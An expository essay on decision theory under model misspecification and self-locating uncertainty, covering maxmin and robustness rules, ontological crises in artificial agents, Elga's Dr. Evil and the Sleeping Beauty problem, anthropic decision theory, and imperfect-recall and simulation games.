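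### Maxmin expected utility

Economists have worked for decades on how to make decisions when the model may be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) begins a survey of their work with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

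No single set of probabilities explains both preferences. Preferring red to black suggests that black has a probability below 1/3, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests that it is above 1/3, because yellow wins in both bets. Formenti regards the preferences as reasonable as well as common, at least when the stakes are high.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows them. The agent has a set *C* of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it values an act *f* at

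min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)],

the lowest expected utility that the act has under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the act with the highest value, which is why the rule is called maxmin expected utility. In the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize and a bet on black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

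Suppose the agent choosing between A and B knows only that the strange scenario's probability lies between 0.001 and 0.05. Both acts have their lowest expected value at 0.05, where A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 7.6, so the agent chooses B. This calculation gives the −100 outcome a weight of only 0.05. It is therefore much less cautious than judging acts by their worst outcomes, which would amount to letting the probability rise to 1.

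The choice depends entirely on the top of the range. If the agent could justify lowering it to 0.015, A would be worth 8.35 and B 7.88, and the agent would choose A. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that maxmin gives the most extreme distributions too much power, since how an act performs under all the moderate ones makes no difference. The objection is especially strong for copies and simulations, where it is hard to say what would make 0.05 too high.

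### A penalty for straying from the baseline

An agent using maxmin still assumes that one of the probability distributions in its set is right. Formenti distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known, ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is right, and misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. An agent that puts the probability of a copy between 0.001 and 0.05 faces ambiguity. If it also suspects that its model of how copies might arise is wrong, it is worried about misspecification.

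Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent dealt with this worry by giving the agent one baseline distribution *q* and letting it consider every other distribution at a price. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, write the value of an act *f* as

V(*f*) = min over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *λR*(*p*‖*q*) }.

One can picture an adversary who chooses the probabilities after the agent has chosen the act. The adversary wants the total to be as low as possible but has to pay for moving away from the baseline. *R* measures the distance moved and *λ* is the price per unit. The distance is relative entropy, which for a single strange scenario is

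*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is now the scenario's baseline probability and *p* the adversary's.

With a baseline probability of 0.01 and *λ* at 50, the adversary does best against act A by raising the probability to about 0.084. This lowers A's expected utility to 0.8, and the penalty adds back 5.3, so A is worth about 6.1. B is worth 7.9, so the agent chooses B. If *λ* is 100, moving the probability carries a larger penalty, A is worth 8.0, and the agent chooses A. The choice switches when *λ* is about 93. The rule approaches ordinary expected utility as *λ* becomes very high and a worst-case rule as *λ* nears zero.

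An agent that adopts this kind of caution will find it far harder to ignore unlikely scenarios than one that maximizes expected utility. Suppose the strange scenario has a baseline probability of one in a million, and keep the ordinary payoffs of 10 for A and 8 for B, and B's payoff of 0 in the strange scenario. Under expected utility, ignoring the scenario is harmless unless A would lose more than about 2 million points there. With *λ* at 50, the limit is only about 521. The adversary's penalty for raising a tiny probability depends on the logarithm of that probability, so the limit grows only logarithmically as the baseline probability shrinks, rather than in proportion to 1/*q*.

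That may only show that *λ* is too low for such cases. Hansen (2026), in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, recommends trying different penalties and inspecting the worst-case probabilities each implies. At the limit of 521 points, the adversary has raised a probability of one in a million to almost 4 per cent. Hansen stresses that such probabilities are not the decision-maker's beliefs, so the agent isn't contradicting itself. It should still ask whether it wants to be that cautious about something it considers a one-in-a-million chance. Hansen and Souganidis (2025), in *Stochastic responses and marginal valuation*, recommend using these adjusted probabilities to estimate what climate change costs society.

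This method protects an agent that has underestimated a scenario's probability, but not one that has set it to 0. With a baseline probability of 0, relative entropy is infinite for any positive *p*, so the adversary always leaves *p* at 0. An agent that relies on the method therefore has a practical reason to follow regularity for any scenario that worries it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the method to an agent with several models. They call a model structured if the agent has substantive reasons for it, such as a scientific theory, and they measure a distribution's distance from the nearest structured model. The agent has no such reasons for the unstructured distributions, which serve only as what the paper calls a "protective belt". If *λ* is infinite, the agent considers only its structured models and the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin.

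An agent can also distrust some parts of a model more than others. Hansen uses separate penalties for doubts about which model is right and for doubts about what each model predicts. According to *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), the two penalties reduce to a single relative-entropy rule exactly when one parameter governs both. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) lets a researcher rely on a model's predictions for certain averages in the data while doubting the rest. Similarly, the walker might trust the weather forecast completely and have doubts only about the copy.

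Doubting a model does not always change the best decision. Andrews and colleagues consider a statistician whose loss is the square of the error in an estimate. If there are no constraints on how the model might be wrong, maximum likelihood, the usual method for someone who trusts the model, is still the best choice in large samples, even though the statistician's estimate of how large the loss could be goes up.

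### Acts that are good enough in most scenarios

Policy analysts often look for an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than for the best act. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this rule, which is called robust satisficing. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the computer tools for applying it. In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They measured each policy in each future by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future.

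In the example with two acts, A has a regret of 0 in the ordinary scenario and 100 in the strange one, while B has regrets of 2 and 0. If the agent accepts any regret up to 5, B is good enough in both scenarios, but A far exceeds the limit in the strange one. This test doesn't use the strange scenario's probability, so the result would be the same if that probability were one in a million. The result does depend on whether the agent considers the scenario plausible enough to include.

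One can apply the rule to probabilities instead of scenarios by asking for what share of the admissible probabilities an act does well enough. Suppose the agent wants an expected utility of at least 7 and considers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.05. B meets this target throughout the range, while A meets it only up to about 0.027, slightly more than half the range.

But measuring the range this way treats each part of it as equally likely, although the method is meant for people who think they have no basis for such judgments. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robust satisficing in general, and say that it may be answerable. The worry is serious for strange scenarios. Someone who claimed to know nothing about the chance of a copy might allow every probability from 0 to 1. A would then be the better act in less than 2 per cent of the range, and the agent would choose B because of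 how it had measured that range.

### Savage's small worlds

All these methods start from a list of scenarios that the agent must already have. Leonard Savage published the axioms behind modern expected utility theory in 1954. Anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a small world.

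In a small world, as Binmore explains it, a decision-maker can consider in advance everything she might learn, notice where her gut feelings conflict, and adjust them until they are consistent. The axioms describe her only after she has done this. Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere to flat-earthers. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to much more.

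An agent's best model must be a small world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. The true hypothesis is therefore missing from the agent's list. A large enough environment may also contain copies of the agent. So the agents with the most reason to think about duplication cannot list every possibility, and no agent can obey regularity for hypotheses it cannot formulate.

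*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts as "a fact of life" that a more detailed list of possibilities can change an agent's decision, and holds that the agent should enlarge its small world as it deliberates. Savage retreated instead to an ideal in which the agent has already implicitly taken everything into account, so more detail cannot change the decision.

The test for harmless neglect shows when enlarging the world matters. If *L* is below the limit, the walker can leave the copy out of a world that contains only rain and sunshine. But neither *L* nor *p* appears in that small world, so she has to look outside it to tell whether it is large enough. That look can be very rough. She doesn't need a theory of copies if she can see that their probability is at most 0.001 and that her choice of umbrella could not make a difference of 999 points.

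*The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) treats an agent's reasoning as a search through small-world models and gives formal conditions under which their probabilities converge on those of a larger model that the agent could never compute. A decision-maker doesn't need this convergence, because her probabilities can be quite inaccurate without changing which act ranks first. For example, A ranks above B whenever the probability is between 0.001 and 0.0196.

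### Values that a better model leaves without an object

A new model may also lack something that the old one contained, and the agent's values may depend on it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an artificial agent that knows only classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. If its designers replace its physics with quantum mechanics, the new model may not refer to atoms at all, and the agent can then no longer work out how good a situation is. The agent lacks coverage, and the scenario responsible is its new view of the actual world rather than a rare exception.

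de Blanc proposes to translate the goal by finding a map *φ* from states of the new model to states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, a new state *s* gets the value *U*(*φ*(*s*)). The map should make the two models predict the same observations and the same effects of the agent's actions, as nearly as possible.

The paper tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten computer searches, each started from random values, matched the old left end to the new left end and the old right end to the new right end. It divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old interior ones. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other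 position gets 0, which is the desired result.

De Blanc's map depends only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labelled. McFadzean would approve, but an egoist could accept this too. Suppose the corridor forked into two identical right ends. The map would presumably match both with the old right end, and the agent would be equally happy to stand at either. An egoist who is about to divide could treat her two successors in the same way.

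The method works only for small models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc. De Blanc suggests that, in practice, programmers might give an agent many possible models and translate its goal into all of them before turning it on. An agent can also wait to translate its goal until it has adopted the new model, provided that nothing it does in the meantime depends on the translation.

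Statisticians face the same difficulty in more ordinary cases. Andrews and colleagues assume that the quantity a researcher wants to estimate still has a definite true value when the model is wrong, but they note a case where this is doubtful. If treating one patient also affects others, "the average outcome without treatment" might mean the average when nobody is treated, or the average for an untreated patient whose neighbours may have been treated. No penalty for misspecification can determine which meaning is intended, so the researcher has to decide which average she wants to estimate.

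### When the argument for a tiny probability may be mistaken

The test for harmless neglect relies on *p*, and an agent usually gets a very small *p* from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the event and S the claim that the argument is sound. Then

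P(X) = P(X | S)P(S) + P(X | not S)P(not S).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If *D* is 10, the reader can harmlessly ignore the catastrophe only when the stakes are below about 10 million points, rather than about 10 billion.

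One in a thousand is a fair estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. An influential analysis put the risk that a collider in the United States would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give an overall chance of error of about 0.3 per cent.

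The safety argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described in 2005, five years after the collider started running. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets had not. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up despite the flaw in the original argument.

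*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if only one argument in 10,000 for such an estimate were unsound, and the chance of disaster in that case were one in a million, the overall probability would be about 10⁻¹⁰, and the original estimate would have almost no effect on it.

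The possibility of error limits how far an argument can lower the probability of copies or simulations. A philosopher who calculates a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ for having a copy should not use that number in the test, because the chance of a mistake in the philosophy is much larger. Allowing for such mistakes hardly matters for the walker, whose credence is 0.001. Ord and colleagues say it matters mainly when the estimate is very low and the stakes are very high. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of error, because all of them would have to fail.

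One could object that a flaw in the argument might just as easily mean the event is less likely than the argument suggested. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is extremely low, almost any other probability is higher. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance.

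The same answer applies to many strange scenarios. Doubts about the case against copies should raise the walker's credence that she has one, but they give her no reason to think a copy would be better off if she took the umbrella than if she left it, or the reverse. Without such a reason, the extra probability supports both acts equally. Dr. Evil does have a reason to favor one act, because he knows which choice would get Dup tortured.

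## Duplication: how much the copies count

Whether Dr. Evil should surrender depends on how likely he thinks it is that he is Dup. Suppose that if he surrenders, he loses 100 points if he is Dr. Evil, because he gives up his plan, and nothing if he is Dup. If he refuses, he loses 1,000 points from torture if he is Dup and nothing if he is Dr. Evil. With a credence of *q* in being Dup, he should surrender when 1,000*q* > 100(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above 1/11. He should therefore surrender if his credence is 1/2, but not if it is 0.05.

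Elga wrote the message so that nothing in it reveals whether the reader is Dr. Evil or his duplicate, Dup. It begins with an apology for not using the reader's name, and it promises Dup good treatment if he surrenders. Before it arrived, Dr. Evil could have resolved to ignore any such message. He was sure who he was, he did not care about duplicates, and a duplicate who felt equally sure of being Dr. Evil would be wrong.

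Elga thinks this resolution fails once the message arrives, since Dr. Evil can no longer use his memories to work out who he is. He can still trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil. Similarly, a woman who has just received someone else's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear, can be sure both that a child once held the bear and that she never did.

### Elga's argument for equal credence

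So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. Elga's principle of indifference specifies how unsure he should be. Two centred worlds are "similar" if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals marked in them could not tell their situations apart. Elga claims that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Because the principle applies only within a single possible world, people can still dismiss the idea that nothing exists except one deluded brain.

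His argument concerns a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in states that neither could tell apart. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

1. It should be 0.1.
2. It should stay at 0.1 if he supposes that he is Al.
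3. It should stay at 0.1 if he supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Write HA for Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TD for his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and so on. Claims 2 and 3 then say that

HA/(HA + TA) = HA/(HA + TD) = 0.1,

so TA = TD. Tails has a credence of 0.9 in total, which makes each of these 0.45. It follows that HA is 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 goes to HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

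Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a variant he calls Coma. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows what Al only supposes in claim 3. Elga says this person has learned nothing about the coin, because someone with these memories would have woken up either way. Otherwise, whoever woke could trust his memories and conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, but nine times out of ten he would be the duplicate.

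Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that the sleeper has learned something relevant, namely that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga lets the coin's known chance fix the sleeper's credence about who he is. Weatherson thinks the sleeper's uncertainty about who he is could instead make him equally uncertain about whether the coin landed heads.

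He draws an analogy with a woman who knows that a friend rolled a die and bet on the horse with that number, but who knows nothing about the horses. At first, she has a firm credence of 1/6 that the die landed on two. If she learns that her friend won, the die must have shown the winning horse's number, and she may no longer have a firm credence in a two because she doesn't know how likely horse two was to win.

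Weatherson would therefore let Dr. Evil have a range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.8, as long as the range is the same for both identities. This preserves the symmetry between the two men without deriving a precise number from ignorance. Using a range makes no practical difference in my example, since all of it lies above 1/11. Even if the range runs from 0 to 1, he should surrender under the maxmin rule, because the worst expected loss is 100 points if he surrenders and 1,000 if he refuses.

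Indifference has more trouble with infinitely many copies. In Weatherson's example, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and gives each copy a serial number that she cannot see. If a copy should give every number equal credence, she must give each one 0, yet she is certain that she has one of them. The usual theory of probability does not allow this, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1.

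### Arbitrary credences and disagreeing twins

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes is willing to give up the rule about infinite sums, but he also offers a version of indifference restricted to finitely many positions. He begins with two duplicates in separate, indistinguishable rooms, both of whom know the set-up. A credence of 0.281 in being in the first room would be consistent, but it seems arbitrary in a way that 1/2 does not.

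Builes thinks we can't favour either hypothesis for being simpler or explaining more, because both describe the same world, with somebody in each room. Even if one room were simpler, the theory that my twin is in it would be no more complicated than the theory that I am.

He also argues that unequal credences lead to an odd disagreement between duplicates. Suppose someone is about to torture the person in the second room, and each duplicate is fairly confident of being in the first. Each then thinks the other will probably suffer, though they have the same evidence and know it. If their credences were equal, they would agree that they are equally likely to suffer.

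Builes objects that a range of credences from 0.317 to 0.753 is as arbitrary as a single credence of 0.281. The least arbitrary range runs from 0 to 1. But on the usual interpretation, an agent with that range is not definitely more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that it is in the first room, which seems wrong.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that evidence depends on an agent's surroundings as well as its experiences. On that view, Dr. Evil's evidence might include the fact that he is on the moon, even though Dup would have the same experiences. Weatherson raises this objection against Elga. Builes avoids it by requiring equal credence only between positions that the agent's evidence leaves open, but Dr. Evil could then accept the principle and still be certain that he is not Dup.

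### Credence as a measure of concern

Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is no correct way to divide credence between duplicates. When she wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, her credences can reflect, well or badly, the biological process that determined when she woke. But no process put the reader of the message into one villain's body rather than the other's. A full physical description includes both men without identifying either as "me". She concludes that any division that obeys the laws of probability is permissible.

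Adlam argues that if one looks for the correct division by asking which credences win the most bets, the answer depends on whose winnings one counts. In an example she adapts from the philosopher David Albert, researchers make five copies of a sleeping person, destroy the original body, and assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. For a year they feed each sleeping copy in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each bets on its own number before it can learn how heavy it is. They think alike, so they all make the same bet.

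If every copy's winnings count equally, all five copies should bet on 1, because two of them will win. But suppose the agent cares about its successors in proportion to their mass, and their mass is proportional to their food. Then the copy with the number 10 has 10/18 of the total mass and the two copies with the number 1 have 2/18 between them, so the best bet is 10. In general, if the agent gives copy *i*'s winnings a weight of *c*ᵢ, it will bet as if its credence in being copy *i* were *c*ᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. On Adlam's view, such credences express how much the agent cares about each copy. An ordinary die is different, because a gambler who knows exactly what she wants must still find out whether the die is loaded.

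Adlam can therefore reply to Builes that the duplicates' disagreement is a sign of irrationality only if there is a correct credence for them to share, which is the point at issue. She also rejects Elga's use of Coma. The two possibilities left open in Coma belong to different possible worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, so the coin's chance can fix the credences there. It does not follow that the chance can fix how Al divides his credence within a single world.

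Adlam seems right about what bets can show, but Dr. Evil has less freedom than her view suggests. He could consistently give the man on the moon a weight of 1 and Dup a weight of 0, and then refuse to surrender. But those weights express selfishness poorly. A selfish man who fears torture cares about himself, not specially about whoever is on the moon, and Dr. Evil doesn't know that he is on the moon. If he wants a policy that favours neither man, equal weights are the obvious choice, and they affect his decision in the same way as Elga's equal credences.

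Adlam's argument also does not help the walker dismiss her copy, because it allows her to divide the 0.001 as she likes but not to lower it.

### The brain race

Elga is uncomfortable with his own conclusion because it might make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have filled his battlestation in advance with 200 brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as he is, and arranged for a machine to torture any that surrendered. When the message arrives, he might then be any of 202 candidates, counting himself and Dup. Elga's principle gives him a credence of 200/202, or about 0.99, that he is one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could reply with thousands of brains that suffer if they do not surrender, and Dr. Evil could then make millions.

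Dr. Evil's memory of building the brains does not show that he isn't one of them, because every brain seems to remember building them too. He can conclude from the memory only that Dr. Evil built them.

So anyone who can make enough copies of an agent can change what it believes about itself without telling it anything false. An agent that follows Adlam could protect itself against this by not caring what happens to brains in vats, but if it is one, the policy will harm it.

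The race is less worrying if the agent doubts that the copies exist. Suppose the walker's credence that she has been duplicated stays at 0.001, however many copies the story contains. Her credence that she is a copy is then 0.0005 if the story has one copy and almost 0.001 if it has a million, and adding more copies can never raise it above 0.001. But this assumes that being in her present position is no evidence that a great many people are in that position. Philosophers have debated this assumption for decades, usually through the Sleeping Beauty problem.

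### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

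"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she was sure on Sunday that she would wake up and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because she could be in any of three awakenings that feel the same, and only one of them follows heads. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, the coin would land heads in about half the runs, but only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Halfer and thirder reasoning give very different results when an unlikely scenario contains many copies. Suppose that in the walker's 0.001 scenario there are 1,000 people in her state, including her. She leaves the scenario's probability at 0.001 if she reasons like a halfer, but multiplies it by 1,000 if she reasons like a thirder. The scenario then has a weight of 1 against 0.999 for the ordinary world, so her credence that she has copies is slightly more than one half.

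Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that settling this dispute would not tell Beauty what to do. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. After tails, she will get the offer twice and, since she cannot tell the days apart, make the same choice both times. The most she should pay depends on whether she counts both purchases or only the one she is making now.

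| Beauty's credence in tails | Top price if she counts only this coupon | Top price if she counts both coupons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| 2/3 | £2/3 | £4/5 |

A halfer who counts both coupons and a thirder who counts one make the same bets, so nobody could infer Beauty's credence from her betting. A thirder who counts both coupons double-counts the second awakening, first in her credence and then in her winnings. She would buy at a price of £0.75, although on Sunday she could work out that this policy loses 12.5p on average.

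Armstrong therefore leaves out credences about which awakening it is. He uses an outsider's probabilities for the coin toss, the fact that the copies will choose alike, and Beauty's values. He then asks what policy she would choose on Sunday. A policy of buying at price *x* leads to one purchase on heads, which loses *x*, and two on tails, each of which gains 1 − *x*.

If Beauty adds up the results of all her awakenings, the policy of buying is worth

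½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. If she treats the awakenings as separate people and cares about their average result, tails is worth only 1 − *x*, and the policy is worth

½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*.

She should then pay at most 1/2. The coin and the coupon are the same in both calculations, so the prices differ only because of how she values her awakenings.

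Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a policy if its later selves will share its preferences. In another version of the problem, a machine creates one or two people depending on the coin, so there is no Beauty on Sunday to make the commitment. He argues that the result still holds because how the agents came into the situation should not affect their choice if the possible outcomes and probabilities are the same. He also extends the result to agents that are not identical, who can treat their choices as linked if all of them believing in the link would make it hold.

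Copies also cause trouble for egoism because selfish agents can value the same bet differently, depending on whom they identify with. Armstrong imagines two possible bodies, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If a fair coin lands heads, only one of them exists, with equal chances, and if it lands tails, both do. Sleeping Beauty is offered a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 after tails. If she cares only about her own body, she loses *x* with probability 1/4, gets nothing with probability 1/4 because only Snow White exists, and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2. Her expected gain is ½ − ¾*x*, so she pays up to 2/3. If she identifies with whoever exists after heads, because that person is psychologically just like her, she loses *x* in both heads cases and pays only up to 1/2.

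### A small chance of a billion copies

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion people, including the agent, are in exactly the same position. Otherwise, the agent is the only one in that position. The agent can choose an act that gives every copy 1 point if there is duplication, or an act that gives the agent 1 point if there is no duplication. All the copies make the same choice.

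An agent that totals points over copies values the first act at 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 points and the second at 0.999999, or about 1, so it should bet on duplication. A billion people with 1 point each average 1 point, so an agent that averages over copies values the first act at only 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001. It also values the second act at about 1, so it can ignore duplication.

Under the test for harmless neglect, the limit on losses here is 0.999999/0.000001 = 999,999 points. If duplication turned out to be real, the averaging agent would lose 1 point by ignoring it, which is far below the limit, while the totalling agent would lose a billion. More copies can make a scenario important to the totaller, just as a higher probability can. Even the walker's scenario could matter to a totaller, since a thousand copies losing 1 point each would together lose more than 999 points.

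Raising the probability as well would be a mistake. A thirder's credence in duplication here is about 0.999, which already reflects the number of copies. An agent that multiplied this credence by a billion would count the copies twice, like the Beauty who pays £4/5.

An averager must also decide whom to include. Armstrong finds that as Beauty includes more outsiders in her average, the most she will pay rises from 1/2 towards 2/3. With *n* outsiders, her top price is 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*), or about 0.65 when *n* is 10. Including outsiders has a large effect on the present example.

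| How the agent values the results | Act that pays if there is duplication | Act that pays if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Total over copies | 1,000 | about 1 |
| Average over copies only | 0.000001 | about 1 |
| Average over copies and 8 billion other people | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An agent that averages over everybody prefers the bet on duplication by a factor of almost 900, nearly the same factor as the totaller. This is because a billion winners raise the average far more than one winner does when the population already contains billions of other people. If the average covers only the copies, the number of winners cancels out. Averaging therefore makes duplication negligible only for an agent that leaves out nearly everyone else.

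Armstrong discusses a larger example, Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder would bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, while one who totals everyone's welfare may accept the extreme odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet.

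This makes the philosopher look less foolish about physics, but the bet is just as extreme. Armstrong concedes that the bet is as counterintuitive as any other in which a huge payoff outweighs a tiny probability. His verdict on the selfish philosopher also depends on the kind of selfishness. By his own reasoning about Snow White, a philosopher who cared only about one particular body would accept the same odds as the altruist.

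Averaging has odd results too. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving some danger, and ten times as many people will ever live if it does. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. They are equally likely to pay, but an agent that averages over everyone who ever lives values the second 5.5 times as much, because it can also pay if humanity dies out, when £1 raises the average more because there are fewer people. Armstrong describes this as a quirk of averaging rather than a reason to expect disaster.

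Neither rule is obviously right, and an agent that has never met a copy may have no settled view about which to use. But it can often choose between acts without settling this. Totalling and averaging will usually agree if both acts treat all the copies alike, or if the number of copies is small compared with (1 − *p*)/*p*. They disagree in the example with a billion copies, so the agent has to decide how much the copies count before it can call the scenario negligible.

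### When a choice after waking matches the best plan

Armstrong judges Beauty's choice by the plan she would have made on Sunday. But once awake, she has to decide with the beliefs she has then, and she may wonder why she should follow Sunday's plan. Computer scientists have studied when that plan and the decision she makes when awake agree, partly because the same program can run in many places, or first in a test and then in real use, with no memory of its other runs.

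*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) examines two combinations of beliefs and decision rules that fit the best advance plan. One pairs a thirder's credences with causal decision theory, on which the agent considers only what its present act will cause. The other pairs a form of halving with evidential decision theory, on which the agent also treats its act as evidence of what its copies will do. These correspond to the two £2/3 cells in the coupon table. Under either combination, an agent that expects to follow the best plan has no reason to depart from it after waking.

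A causal thirder may also have no reason to depart from a worse plan. Suppose two copies each decide whether to press a button, and their shared cause gains 3 points if both press, 1 if neither does and 0 if only one does. The best plan is for both to press, but a causal thirder who expects the other copy not to press also expects to gain 1 point by not pressing and 0 by pressing, so never pressing is stable too. Pressing with probability 1/4 is also stable, since both acts then have an expected value of 0.75, and it is the worst plan of all. An evidential agent avoids these worse plans here because it assumes that the other copy will do as it does.

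Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, find the same pattern in a more complicated case about twin bank robbers. The best plan, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is stable. So are always defecting and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst plan available.

Cooper and colleagues mainly ask whether treating predictions as simulations can make causal decision theory agree with the best plan. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, because the prediction is already made. But if the agent has credence 1/2 that it is a simulation run by the predictor, leaving the $1,000 is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.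 Cooper and colleagues extend this to less accurate predictors and prove that suitable beliefs make the best plan stable whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump suddenly, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs make the best plan stable.

The best plan is stable, but it can be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard even when all decision points look the same to the agent, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The plans that are stable for a causal thirder correspond to points where small changes to the plan don't improve it. Ordinary step-by-step search can therefore be used to look for them, but it may stop at a poor one.

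The match also holds for gamblers who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible, rather than to maximise their expected payoff. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty is such a gambler and stakes part of her wealth each time she wakes. If she is offered even odds on tails, she should stake a third of her wealth each time, whether she works this out on Sunday or after waking with a thirder's credences.

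*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies these ideas to two agents who would normally betray each other. Before acting, they watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on. If each attempt to start another simulation has a 1 per cent chance of failing, there are on average 99 simulated encounters for every real one. An agent that betrays its partner will therefore probably do so in a simulation, where betrayal gains nothing and warns the partner. This makes cooperation stable, and the result is the same whether one analyses the game from outside or from the position of an agent that doesn't know which level it is on.

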